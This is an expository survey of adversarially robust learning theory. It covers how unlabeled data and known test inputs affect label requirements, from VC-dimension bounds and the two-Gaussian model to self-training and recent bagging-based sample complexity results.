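# Unlabeled data and known test inputs in adversarially robust learning: what is proved and what experiments show

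## Robust error, and three ways to give a learner data

A classifier is a function from inputs, such as photographs, to labels, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A trained classifier can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly. Adversarially robust learning aims to produce classifiers that resist such changes. It tends to take more data than ordinary learning, and the labels, which usually come from people, are the expensive part of that data. Much research therefore studies how far unlabeled inputs, which cost far less, can replace labeled ones.

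A photograph of a stop sign can be stored as a list of pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. Suppose an attacker adds noise that changes each pixel by at most 0.03. The picture looks the same to a person, but a classifier that recognized the original may now return "speed limit". *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) mentions this kind of attack along with a physical one, in which small stickers on a real traffic sign fool a self-driving car.

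To prove anything about such attacks one has to fix what the attacker may do. The perturbation set U(x) contains every input that the attacker may put in place of x. For the noisy photograph it contains all images that differ from x by at most 0.03 in each pixel; for stickers it would be a different and messier set. The robust error of a classifier h is then

R(h) = probability, over a random input x with true label y, that h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x).

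A single z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ y makes x count as a robust error. Standard error counts x only when h(x) ≠ y, so it never exceeds robust error if U(x) contains x.

A one-dimensional example shows how standard error and robust error can differ. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label is 1 from 0.5 upward and 0 below, and the attacker can move any input by up to 0.05. The classifier that switches from 0 to 1 at 0.5 has zero standard error. Its robust error is 0.1, because the attacker can push every input between 0.45 and 0.55 across the switch, and no other switch point gives a lower robust error.

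### What counts as learning

In learning theory, the learner's goal is to do about as well as the best classifier in a class fixed in advance, here all the thresholds on the line. Let η be the lowest robust error in the class. The problem is robustly realizable if η is zero, and the general case, in which η may be above zero, is called agnostic. The evenly spread inputs above give η = 0.1, even though a threshold fits the true labels perfectly. If no inputs fell between 0.45 and 0.55, the problem would be robustly realizable.

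The obvious way to learn is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which chooses a classifier in the class that makes the fewest robust errors on the training sample. Adversarial training, the usual method for neural networks, approximates RERM by searching for damaging perturbations of the training inputs and fitting the network to them.

The sample complexity is the smallest number of independent labeled examples with which some learner reaches robust error at most ε in the realizable case, or at most η + ε in the agnostic case, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ε is the tolerated error, and δ allows for an unlucky sample. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner must have at least a 95% chance of producing a classifier whose robust error is at most one percentage point above zero in the realizable case, or above η in the agnostic case. This guarantee must hold for every realizable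 distribution in the first case and for every distribution in the second, and much of what follows depends on that requirement.

The answer depends on how rich the class is, and the standard measure of richness is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labeling those points 0 or 1, it contains a classifier that produces that labeling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point, because the switch can go below the point to give it a 1 or above it to give it a 0. They cannot shatter two points, because no threshold gives 1 to the left point and 0 to the right one, so their VC dimension is 1. Axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4. In ordinary classification, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

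The dual VC dimension swaps the roles of points and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers that can produce every pattern of outputs as the point varies. Two thresholds at 0.3 and 0.6 output (0, 0), (1, 0) or (1, 1) depending on the point, but never (0, 1), so the dual VC dimension of thresholds is also 1. As Montasser notes, the dual is always less than 2^(VC+1). Some classes come close to that exponential limit, but for linear classifiers and some neural networks the two dimensions are equal or polynomially related. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) also uses two measures, VC_U and RS_U, that account for whole perturbation sets.

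RERM always returns a member of the class, so it is a proper learner. An improper learner may return something else, such as a majority vote among several members. A vote among three thresholds is just the middle threshold, so it stays in the class, but a vote among rectangles need not be a rectangle. The distinction matters little in ordinary classification, where proper learners succeed on every learnable class. It matters more under attack, because Montasser proves that there are classes on which every proper learner fails.

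### Three settings

Researchers compare three ways of supplying the learner with data.

| Setting | What the learner receives | What it must output | Where its errors count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Labeled examples | A classifier | Future inputs, after the attack |
| Semi-supervised | Labeled examples and further inputs without labels | A classifier | Future inputs, after the attack |
| Transductive | Labeled examples and the test inputs, after the attack | Labels for those test inputs only | Those test inputs |

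The supervised and semi-supervised settings are both inductive, meaning that the learner must choose a rule before seeing the inputs it will be tested on. In the semi-supervised setting, the unlabeled inputs are unperturbed draws from the same distribution as the labeled ones. Attias and colleagues measure sample complexity separately for labeled and unlabeled examples, because only the labels are hard to obtain. The best-known practical method is robust self-training, in which a first classifier labels the unlabeled inputs.

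In the transductive setting of *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021), training and test examples come from the same distribution. The attacker knows the learner's algorithm, sees all the examples and their labels, and replaces each test input x with some z in U(x). The learner then receives the labeled training data and the altered test inputs, and must label the whole test batch. Its score is the average error on that batch under the worst choice of replacements. The transductive learner therefore gets its unlabeled inputs after the attack, whereas the semi-supervised learner gets them before any attack.

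### Unlabeled data without an attacker

If U(x) contains only x, robust and standard error are the same. Unlabeled data then does not improve the rate at which labels reduce error, if the guarantee must hold for all distributions. In the realizable case, learning a class of VC dimension d takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε labels, with or without unlabeled data.

The reason, as Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019) point out in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, is that the hard distribution sits on a fixed set of d points that the class shatters and does not depend on the learner. A standard version of the construction puts probability 1 − 4ε on one point, divides the remaining 4ε equally among the other d − 1, and chooses the labels by coin flips. Because the class shatters the points, some classifier in it fits any outcome of the flips. With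 (d − 1)/(8ε) labeled examples, the learner sees on average at most half of the rare points. The unseen ones have total probability at least 2ε on average, and the learner can only guess their labels, so its average error is still at least ε. Unlimited unlabeled inputs would reveal where the points are and how often each occurs, but nothing about their labels. Steve Hanneke found an algorithm that needs only the same order of labeled examples and no unlabeled data, so in the worst case unlabeled data can reduce the number of labeled examples needed by at most a constant factor.

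On particular distributions, the gain can be large. *Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) gives a simple case with n points and a class of classifiers, each of which gives all but about √n of the points the same label. With n = 10,000, at most 100 points are exceptions. The VC dimension is at least 100, so the worst-case bound requires hundreds or thousands of labels. If the inputs are evenly spread, however, a learner that sees one labeled example and predicts its label everywhere has an expected error of at most about 2 percent. But this strategy can fail badly on a distribution that favors the exceptions. Certifying in advance that the error is small requires checking that the inputs are evenly spread, which takes on the order of √n unlabeled inputs.

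In that example, the learner could have made the same prediction by luck without any unlabeled data. Golovnev and colleagues give a case where a learner that doesn't know the distribution needs more labels. The inputs are strings of n bits, and each classifier in the class reads off one fixed position. In each distribution they consider, one position is a fair coin and every other position is 1 only with small probability ε. A learner that knows the distribution knows which position is the coin. The other positions are interchangeable up to an error of about 2ε, so the learner only has to choose between the coin position and any one of the others, and the number of labels this takes does not grow with n. A learner that doesn't know the distribution needs a number of labels that grows like log n, because when there are very many positions that are rarely 1, some will match the labels by chance.

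That gap is as large as the VC dimension of the class, which is about log₂ n, and no gap of a larger order is possible for classes of finite VC dimension. But this result is asymptotic. With the constants in the proofs, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound only when n is far too large to occur in practice. Golovnev and colleagues found no gap for the class of all functions on a domain, so whether knowing the distribution helps depends on the structure of the class as well as its VC dimension.

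This is still the accepted picture in 2026, and recent work mostly refines what happens on favorable distributions. *Relatively Smart* shows that a supervised learner can compete with the error guarantees that can be certified from unlabeled data, but it needs roughly the square of the number of labeled examples. *Relatively Smart II* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) shows that the additional examples can all be unlabeled, so the number of labeled examples does not increase. The method is not practical. The paper also proves that a learner that accesses the hypothesis class only through a reasonable number of calls to an error-minimizing routine cannot achieve most of this reduction in labeled examples, even if it is given the exact distribution.

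### Known test inputs without an attacker

In ordinary learning, labeling a given batch of inputs is hardly easier than finding a rule for all future inputs. The argument for this is short, so it is given here in full.

An inductive learner can trivially be used as a transductive one, by training it and applying its classifier to the batch. Montasser and colleagues describe how to go the other way and use a good transductive learner to label one new input x. They split the n training examples at random into two halves and hide the labels on one half. They then replace one of the inputs in that half with x, shuffle them, and run the transductive learner. Because x comes from the same distribution as the other inputs and is shuffled among them, the learner's chance of mislabeling x equals its average error on the batch. This method leaves only half of the labels for training, so it increases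 the number of labeled examples needed by a constant factor. The resulting rule is typically improper, because the transductive learner runs afresh for every new x and may produce a different classifier each time.

Lower bounds are consistent with this. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz (2016), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification*, proved that a transductive learner also needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε labels when the test batch is at least as large as the training set. Their proof again uses shattered points with random labels, so seeing a test point in advance doesn't help the learner predict its label if the point never occurred in training. For independent draws, Hanneke's algorithm matches the bound up to constants without using the test inputs.

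These lower bounds cover only the realizable case. Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, compares ordinary learning with a game in which an adversary fixes a data set and the learner must fill in one randomly chosen missing label. In the realizable case, the two match up to low-order factors. In the agnostic case, there could still be a gap of order 1/ε in the number of examples, though researchers have ruled this out for classification with two labels.

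Without an attacker, neither extra unlabeled inputs nor access to the test inputs helps much in the worst case. Both arguments rely on each input being a single point that reaches the learner unchanged, so their conclusions may not hold when an attacker can replace each input with any point from a set of possible replacements.

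## Theorems for assumed data distributions: the Gaussian model and its extensions

The worst-case argument against unlabeled data relies on distributions in which an input's position carries no information about its label. In real data, inputs of the same class often lie near one another, so the arrangement of the unlabeled inputs can reveal much of the labeling. A theorem can include this structure by assuming a particular family of distributions, and early work on robustness usually assumed two Gaussian clusters, one for each label. For these clusters, robust learning requires many more labels than ordinary learning, but unlabeled inputs can replace nearly all of the extra labels.

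### The two-Gaussian model

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Gaussian model. The version below uses the scaling from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019). In this section, d is the number of coordinates of an input (not a VC dimension), and ε is the size of the attack (not the tolerated error).

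The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yμ + noise.

Here μ is a fixed vector of d numbers that the learner doesn't know, and the noise in each coordinate is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Inputs labeled +1 form a round cloud centered at μ, and those labeled −1 form an identical cloud centered at −μ. The attacker may shift each coordinate by at most ε, so U(x) is a cube around x.

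Carmon and colleagues set ‖μ‖² = d, so that a typical coordinate of μ has size 1. They set σ = (n₀d)^(1/4) and let ε be at most 1/2. The number n₀ controls how noisy the problem is and is roughly the number of labels that gives useful standard accuracy.

If d = 1,000,000, n₀ = 1, ε = 1/2 and every coordinate of μ equals 1, then σ is about 31.6. A single coordinate is almost useless because its signal is 1 and its noise is 31.6, and the attacker can cancel half of the signal. Someone who knew μ could add up all the coordinates. The sum would be about +1,000,000 or −1,000,000, with a standard deviation of 31,600, and the attacker could move it by at most 500,000. A nearly perfect robust classifier therefore exists, and the only difficulty is estimating μ well enough.

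### From labels to accuracy

The simplest estimate of μ is θ, the average of yx over the n labeled examples. Multiplying by the label gives examples from both classes the same distribution, so each yx equals μ plus noise. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate from σ to σ/√n. The classifier predicts the sign of θ·x.

For any such θ, the quantity y(θ·x) is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. It has mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖. Write φ for the angle between θ and μ, and Q(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds t. Since θ·μ = ‖θ‖√d cos φ,

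standard error = Q((√d/σ) cos φ).

The best attack shifts every coordinate by ε in whichever direction hurts. This lowers y(θ·x) by ε times the sum of the absolute values of θ's coordinates, which is at most ε√d‖θ‖. Therefore

robust error ≤ Q((√d/σ)(cos φ − ε)).

In the example, √d/σ is 31.6. If the cosine of the angle between an estimate and μ is 1/31.6, the standard error is Q(1), or 16 percent, so an estimate can be almost perpendicular to μ and still classify well. To guarantee robustness, the cosine has to exceed ε, which is 1/2, so the angle must be below 60 degrees.

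The number of labels determines the angle. The squared length of θ is about d + dσ²/n, of which d comes from μ and the rest from noise, so cos²φ is about n/(n + σ²). With n = n₀ labels, (√d/σ) cos φ is close to 1, which gives the 16 percent. For cos φ to reach ε, n has to be about ε²σ² when ε is small. Substituting σ² = √(n₀d) turns this into

n ≈ n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀).

In the example, this is 250. If d quadruples while n₀ stays fixed, the requirement for robust accuracy doubles, but the number of labels needed for useful standard accuracy does not change.

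The table gives the errors that these formulas produce for the example, using the actual sum of absolute values instead of its upper bound.

| Labels | Angle between θ and μ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88° | 16% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 84° | 0.08% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 72° | nearly 0 | 99.9% |
| 250 | 63° | nearly 0 | 7% |
| 400 | 58° | nearly 0 | below 0.01% |

With 100 labels, the classifier is essentially perfect on untouched inputs and wrong on almost every attacked one.

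Carmon and colleagues prove a general version. If ε²√(d/n₀) is above some constant, n₀ labels give an expected standard error of at most 1/3, and 4n₀ε²√(d/n₀) labels, or 1,000 in the example, give an expected robust error of at most 1/1000. The gap looks larger than it is because the two error levels are very different. If both errors are held to 0.1 percent, the example needs about 10 labels for standard accuracy and about 330 for robust accuracy. The gap still grows with the square root of d, because the number needed for standard accuracy hardly changes as d increases.

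### Why no other learner escapes

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no method can succeed with many fewer labels than averaging needs. They draw μ at random, with each coordinate a standard Gaussian number. The best estimate of μ from n labeled examples, z, is the average shrunk towards zero. Given the training data, a new +1 input follows a Gaussian distribution centered at z, and a new −1 input follows one with the same spread centered at −z.

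Suppose no coordinate of z is larger than ε in absolute value. The attacker can then subtract z from every +1 input and add it to every −1 input, which gives the two classes the same distribution. No classifier can tell them apart, so every classifier has robust error of at least one half. This attacker needs to know the training data but not the classifier.

Each coordinate of z has standard deviation √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of d such coordinates is bigger by a factor of about √(2 log d). This is why a logarithm appears in the result. In the scaling of Carmon and colleagues, every learner has an expected robust error of at least (1/2)(1 − 1/d) if

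n ≤ n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀) / (8 log d).

The upper and lower bounds on the number of labels grow with d at the same rate, except for the logarithm, but they can differ greatly for a particular d. In the example, the lower bound is 250/110, which shows only that one or two labels are not enough. The more exact formula from Schmidt's proof shows that 8 labels still leave a robust error of about 49 percent. Between 8 and a few hundred labels, the theorem doesn't settle what the best learner could do.

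The argument also assumes that the learner gets information about μ only from labeled examples. Unlabeled inputs provide information about μ too, since they show where the two clouds are, though not which label each has.

### Self-training closes the gap in labels

Carmon and colleagues first average yx over the n labeled examples to get a classifier. They use it to assign a pseudo-label ỹ to each of ñ unlabeled inputs, then average ỹx over those inputs to get the final estimate. Neither stage involves an attack, because in this model an estimate that points close enough to μ is automatically robust.

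It may seem odd that this works, since the first classifier gets 16 percent of the pseudo-labels wrong in the example. To see why it does, write each unlabeled input as yμ plus noise, where y is its true but hidden label. The final estimate is then

γμ + (average of ỹ × noise),

where γ is the fraction of correct pseudo-labels minus the fraction of wrong ones. With 84 percent right and 16 percent wrong, γ is about 0.68. The mistakes shorten μ by about a third. But the classifier uses only the sign of θ·x, so the length of θ makes no difference.

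The noise term mostly averages out, even though the pseudo-labels depend on the noise in the inputs. The first classifier uses only an input's component along one direction, that of its own estimate. In the other d − 1 directions, the noise is independent of the pseudo-label, so its average shrinks as 1/√ñ, just as it would with true labels. Along the one remaining direction, the average may not shrink, but it is at most of order σ, which is about 32 in the example, against a signal of length 680. The mistaken pseudo-labels therefore hardly rotate the estimate. With 72,000 unlabeled inputs, the final estimate lies about 10 degrees from μ, compared with 88 degrees for the estimate from one label.

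The theorem is as follows. There is a constant such that, if ε²√(d/n₀) is above it, n₀ labeled examples and

ñ ≥ 288 · n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀)

unlabeled ones give an expected robust error of at most 1/1000. In the example, this means one label and 72,000 unlabeled inputs, where the corresponding theorem for labels alone asks for 1,000 labels.

The factor of 72 between 288 and 4 comes mostly from loose bounds in the proof. Carmon and colleagues allow γ to be as small as 1/6, which contributes a factor of 36, and a loose bound on the noise contributes another factor of 2. With the actual γ of 0.68, an unlabeled input is worth about 0.47 of a labeled one, so about 700 unlabeled inputs would replace 330 labeled ones. The printed proof has several reversed signs, but the argument holds once they are corrected.

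Unlabeled inputs also reduce the standard error here, from 16 percent to practically zero, but ten labels would reduce it nearly as much. Unlabeled inputs replace more labels when the goal is robustness, because robustness requires a much more accurate direction.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) independently proved a similar result in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*. They use the same two-stage averaging with a single labeled example, and with high probability achieve robust error of at most 1 percent using on the order of ε²√d unlabeled inputs. Their appendix shows that 256ε²√d unlabeled inputs suffice for ε between (1/4)d^(−1/4) and 1/4, and that 100 suffice for smaller ε.

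Their noise level is much lower, with σ at most d^(1/4)/32. For d = 1,000,000, this bound is about 1, and by the angle formula, one labeled example at that noise level gives a robust classifier without unlabeled data. With these constants, the unlabeled inputs only become necessary when d reaches the hundreds of millions. The theorem is correct about how the requirement grows, but it doesn't show that unlabeled data reduces the number of labeled examples needed at ordinary dimensions.

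### One label as one bit

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion without pseudo-labels in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. They use principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the unlabeled inputs are most spread out. In the example, the average squared size of an input is σ², or 1,000, along any direction perpendicular to μ, and σ² + d, or 1,001,000, along μ. With enough inputs, the direction of greatest spread is therefore close to the line through μ and −μ.

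The unlabeled inputs don't show which end of the line has the label +1. One labeled example is enough to determine this, because its projection onto the line is about 1,000 in one direction or the other, with a standard deviation of only 32. Zhai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this method gives a robust error of at most 1 percent for ε up to 1/2, if d is large enough and the number of unlabeled inputs is of order d. Self-training has been proved to work with only order ε²√d, but both figures are upper bounds, so they don't show that principal component analysis is less efficient.

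Both methods depend on the model's clusters matching the labels so closely that a learner that has found the clusters has almost nothing left to learn about the labeling. The coin-flip distributions in the worst-case argument lack this property.

### When some of the unlabeled data is wrong

Unlabeled inputs collected in bulk usually include some that are irrelevant to the task. Carmon and colleagues model this by drawing only a fraction α of the unlabeled inputs from the two clusters and the rest from noise centered at zero. The pseudo-labels of these noise inputs are meaningless, so the inputs add as much noise to the final average as any others but no signal. This multiplies the signal in the average by α, and making up for the loss takes 1/α² times as many unlabeled inputs.

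If half the inputs are irrelevant, the guarantee in the example requires 288,000 unlabeled inputs instead of 72,000. Of the 288,000, 144,000 are relevant, so the number of relevant inputs needed has doubled. Carmon and colleagues also show that, at least for some μ, self-training fails when ñ is smaller than the required number by more than a constant factor. This lower bound applies only to their self-training method, so another method might handle irrelevant data better.

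Data from a shifted distribution can do more damage, because collecting more of it doesn't help. Suppose the unlabeled inputs come from two clusters centered at ν and −ν, where ν is μ with the signs of some coordinates reversed. With enough unlabeled inputs, self-training learns a direction close to ν. If 10 percent of the signs are reversed, the cosine of the angle between ν and μ is 0.8, well above ε = 1/2, and the resulting classifier is still robust.

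If 30 percent are reversed, the cosine falls to 0.4. The formulas above then give a standard error near zero and a robust error above 99 percent, so a test on unperturbed inputs would not detect the problem.

### Splitting robust error into accuracy and stability

The Gaussian calculations depend on the exact shape of the clouds. Zhai and colleagues also give a short argument that holds for any distribution and explains why labels might matter less for robustness than for accuracy. Suppose a classifier f makes a robust error on x, so that f(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x). Then either f(x) ≠ y, or f(x) = y and f(z) differs from f(x). Hence

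robust error ≤ P(f(x) ≠ y) + P(f(z) ≠ f(x) for some z in U(x)).

The accuracy term is the standard error, and estimating it requires labels. The stability term is the probability that the attacker can change the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. It doesn't involve the label y, so a learner can measure it on unlabeled inputs.

In the threshold example from the previous section, the true label switches at 0.5 and the attacker can move an input by 0.05. A classifier that switches at 0.6 has a standard error of 0.1, from the inputs between 0.5 and 0.6. Its stability term is also 0.1, from the inputs within 0.05 of its switch. The bound is therefore 0.2, which is higher than the true robust error of 0.15 because it counts the inputs between 0.55 and 0.6 in both terms.

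If U(x) contains x, the bound is at most twice the robust error. A wrong prediction on x is itself a robust error. If f(z) differs from f(x) for some z in U(x), at least one of the two predictions differs from y, which is also a robust error. Each term is therefore at most the robust error, so making both terms small is necessary as well as sufficient for robustness.

Zhai and colleagues turn the split into a statistical guarantee by applying a standard bound to the accuracy term. With probability at least 1 − δ, this term is at most the error on the n labeled examples, plus the Rademacher complexity of the class (a measure of how well its members can fit random labels), plus 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)). They leave the stability term as a probability under the true distribution of inputs. A learner must estimate that probability from a sample, and they left to future work the question of how many unlabeled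 inputs this takes for a general class.

The split shows which part of the problem needs labels, but not how many labels unlabeled data saves. A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable but useless, so to save labels the learner must find a classifier that is both stable and accurate. It also needs some reason to expect that stability narrows the choice of classifiers. Uesato and colleagues use the same split and cite an image classifier with 87 percent standard accuracy and 46 percent robust accuracy, where instability is clearly the larger part of the problem.

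### Expansion instead of Gaussian clouds

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives such a reason without assuming Gaussian data. It defines a set B(x) of allowed transformations of x, which contains every point within a small distance of some augmented version of x, such as a cropped or flipped image. Two inputs are neighbors if their transformation sets overlap.

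Their main assumption, called expansion, is that each class is well connected. If a region contains at most a fraction a of a class, then the region and its neighbors together must contain at least c times as much of the class as the region alone (or all of it), for some c greater than 1. A class made of two clumps with no neighbors between them would violate this if either clump contained at most a fraction a of the class, because that clump would have no neighbors in the rest of the class. They also assume separation, meaning that the true label rarely changes within B(x).

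Under these assumptions, self-training can correct its own pseudo-labels. If 10 percent of a class has wrong pseudo-labels and c = 3, the neighborhood of those examples holds at least 30 percent of the class, so at least 20 percent of the class is correctly labeled neighbors. Self-training then fits a new classifier to the pseudo-labels while also training it to give neighbors the same label. If the new classifier kept the wrong label on all of the mislabeled 10 percent and stayed consistent with the neighbors, it would contradict the correct pseudo-labels of that 20 percent, whereas switching the mislabeled examples to the correct label contradicts only 10 percent. Wei and colleagues prove that the best solution removes errors in this way and is more accurate than the classifier that produced the pseudo-labels.

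Their theorem concerns standard accuracy, but the split connects it to robustness. The penalty for inconsistency is the probability that the classifier labels some point in B(x) differently from x, which is the stability term with B(x) in place of U(x). If this penalty is small on unlabeled data and the theorem guarantees a small standard error, then the robust error is small for any attack that stays inside B(x).

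In a version with no labels, Wei and colleagues prove that a classifier recovers the true classes, up to their names, if it is consistent and predicts every class often enough. Labels are then needed only to name the classes. This generalizes the Gaussian model, where the only missing information was which cluster to call +1.

The result also holds when the labeled data come from a different distribution than the test data, as long as the classifier trained on them gives good enough pseudo-labels on the test distribution and that distribution satisfies the assumptions. The unlabeled inputs must still come from the test distribution. In the Gaussian example with flipped signs, the unlabeled inputs were instead the ones from the wrong distribution.

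Earlier guarantees for methods that essentially reconstruct the distribution required a number of unlabeled inputs exponential in the dimension. The bounds of Wei and colleagues are polynomial if a neural network can separate the classes by a wide margin. Their weakness is that they assume expansion, a property of the true distribution that cannot be checked on a training set because its points are too far apart to be neighbors. Wei and colleagues instead tested expansion on images from a generative model, whose whole distribution they could search. They found correctly classified neighbors for typical mistakes, which makes the assumption plausible for images but does not establish it for any real dataset.

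### Soft labels and an attacker with a shared budget

Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, change both the attacker and the assumption about the data. Their attacker is limited in how far it can move inputs on average across the whole distribution, so it can move some inputs a long way and leave others unchanged. A perturbation set U(x), by contrast, imposes the same kind of limit on every input separately.

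For an unlabeled input, the learner computes the loss under attack for each possible label and combines these losses into one number using a parameter λ. At λ = −∞ it takes the smallest loss, which amounts to treating its best guess as the true label, as ordinary self-training does. At λ = 0 it takes the average, and at λ = +∞ it takes the largest. If the two possible labels of an input have losses of 0.2 and 2.0, these three choices give 0.2, 1.1 and 2.0, and λ = −1 gives about 0.74. Intermediate values act like soft labels, which keep some uncertainty about the input's class.

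Najafi and colleagues bound the true risk under attack whenever the labeled fraction of the data exceeds a quantity they call the minimum supervision ratio. This ratio depends on how well the class of models suits the distribution of inputs. The learner's parameters can be adjusted to lower the ratio, but this weakens the bound. If the class suits the data badly, the learner has to use a positive λ, which is the pessimistic setting. The guarantee covers many more situations than the Gaussian theorems. But it includes no lower bound for learners that use only labeled data, so it can't establish that unlabeled data saves any given number of labels.

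### A case where robust training harms standard accuracy

Unlabeled inputs can also correct a side effect of robust training. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues constructed a regression problem, in which the learner predicts a number instead of a class, in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019). Most inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie slightly to either side of one. The correct output is the nearest whole number plus random noise, so the true function looks like a staircase.

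From a small sample, a standard learner fits a straight line, which is not robust but is nearly right at every whole number, including those missing from the sample. A robust learner has to be flat around each training point, so it fits a staircase, and it gets the steps wrong where it has no data. Its error on unperturbed inputs is therefore larger than the standard learner's, even though the true function is perfectly robust.

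The robust learner lacks inputs at the other steps, and these don't need labels. The straight line already gives roughly correct outputs there, which the learner can use as pseudo-labels. In simulations, adding 1,000 unlabeled inputs mostly removed the drop in standard accuracy. The problem is convex, so the original drop can't be due to training getting stuck in a poor solution. Raghunathan and colleagues show the benefit of unlabeled inputs in simulations but do not prove a theorem about it.

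### How far a result for one family carries

A lower bound proved for one family of distributions also applies to any larger family that contains it. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learner needs many labels on the Gaussian clouds, so any guarantee for a larger family that includes those clouds must allow for at least as many. An upper bound does not automatically extend in this way, because the method behind it may rely on properties that other distributions lack. Averaging, for example, works on the clouds because they are round, have equal spread and lie opposite each other.

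The label gap can disappear when the distribution changes slightly. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with its class pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. With τ of order d^(−1/4), one labeled example again suffices for a standard error of at most 1 percent. Learning a robust linear classifier again takes far more labels, on the order of √d up to logarithms when ε is comparable to τ. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before classifying undoes every attack with ε below 1. One label is then enough for robust accuracy too, so there is no gap for unlabeled data to close.

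The two models are equally easy to learn without an attacker, so the difficulty of standard learning does not predict which one will have a gap. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar contrast on images, where a rounding step greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on nearly black-and-white digits but made no clear difference on color photographs.

The Gaussian model is an easy case. Linear classifiers of the kind used here have VC dimension d, so a guarantee for every distribution needs on the order of d labels even without an attacker. In the example, d is a million, far more than the 330 labels needed there. A gap between 10 and 330 labels on one favorable distribution is therefore compatible with little or no gap in the worst case. Carmon and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether enough unlabeled data closes every gap between standard and robust learning. Answering that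 requires theorems that assume nothing about the distribution, starting with how many labels robust learning needs without unlabeled data.

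## Theorems for every distribution: what robustness costs with labels alone

How much unlabeled inputs help depends on what a learner can do without them. From 2019 until August 2026, the best guarantee for robust learning on every distribution from labeled data alone could require exponentially more labels than ordinary learning. Two preprints have now shown that robust learning needs only a constant factor more, if the learner may return a vote among classifiers. In this section, ε is again the tolerated error, and d is the VC dimension of the class.

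### A class on which RERM fails

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) that robust learning can fail even in a class of VC dimension 1. One example uses 300 inputs, all with the true label 1, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each classifier in the class labels everything 1 except for 100 points, one in the perturbation set of each of 100 inputs. The class contains one classifier for every choice of 100 inputs, and no two classifiers label the same point 0. None of the points labeled 0 are among the 300 inputs themselves, so every classifier has zero standard error.

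To shatter two points, a class needs one classifier that labels both points 0 and another that labels only the first point 0. Here, at most one classifier labels any given point 0, so the VC dimension is 1.

Suppose the data come evenly from 200 of the 300 inputs. One classifier has all its flaws on the other 100, so the problem is robustly realizable. A learner with 100 examples sees at most 100 different inputs and can avoid flaws on those. At least 200 inputs remain, and the examples don't show which of them occur in the data. If the learner has to return a member of the class, the classifier it returns has 100 flaws, and on average at least 50 of them fall on inputs that do occur. The classifier's robust error is therefore at least 25 percent on average.

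This applies to RERM and to every other proper learner. A larger sample would solve this particular problem, but for any given sample size, proper learners fail on the same construction with more inputs. By combining constructions of all sizes, Montasser and colleagues obtained a single class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples. The usual argument for RERM requires that, with enough data, the robust error on the sample is close to the true robust error for all classifiers in the class at once. This condition does not hold here because the classifiers can make robust errors on almost any combination of inputs, even though the class has VC dimension 1.

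A majority vote among any three of the classifiers avoids the problem. No two classifiers share a flaw, so the vote labels every point 1 and has zero robust error.

### The first learner that works for every class

Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds on every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation sets. Their learner works in four steps:

1. It runs RERM on every subset of the sample that has a certain small size, on the order of d.
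2. It lists all perturbations of all training examples, treating two perturbations as one if the classifiers from the first step all label them identically. This makes the list finite.
3. It builds a vote by boosting, which means repeatedly adding a classifier that does well on the perturbations the earlier ones got wrong. In the end, at least 5/9 of the votes are correct on every perturbation in the list.
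4. It keeps only a number of voters on the order of VC*, the dual VC dimension, chosen so that the majority stays correct everywhere.

About d training examples determine each voter, so about d · VC* examples determine the whole vote. If a learner can rebuild its classifier from k of its n examples, the other n − k act as a test set. A classifier with no robust errors on them probably has a true robust error of at most about (k log n)/n. The learner therefore needs on the order of d · VC*/ε labels, times a logarithmic factor.

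For d = 10, VC* can be as large as 2,047, which makes the product of d and VC* 20,470. Montasser and colleagues asked whether the dependence on d could be linear and suggested considering bagging, an old method that trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a vote.

### Two preprints remove the exponential factor

Montasser (2026) answered this question in August, in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) answered it in September, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. Both papers use bagging with RERM. The table omits constant factors and terms that depend on δ.

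| Learner | Labels, realizable case | Labels, agnostic case | Calls to RERM, realizable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | d · VC*/ε, times a logarithm | d · VC*/ε², times logarithms | n^d |
| Montasser, 2026 | d/ε | d/ε², times logarithms | VC* |
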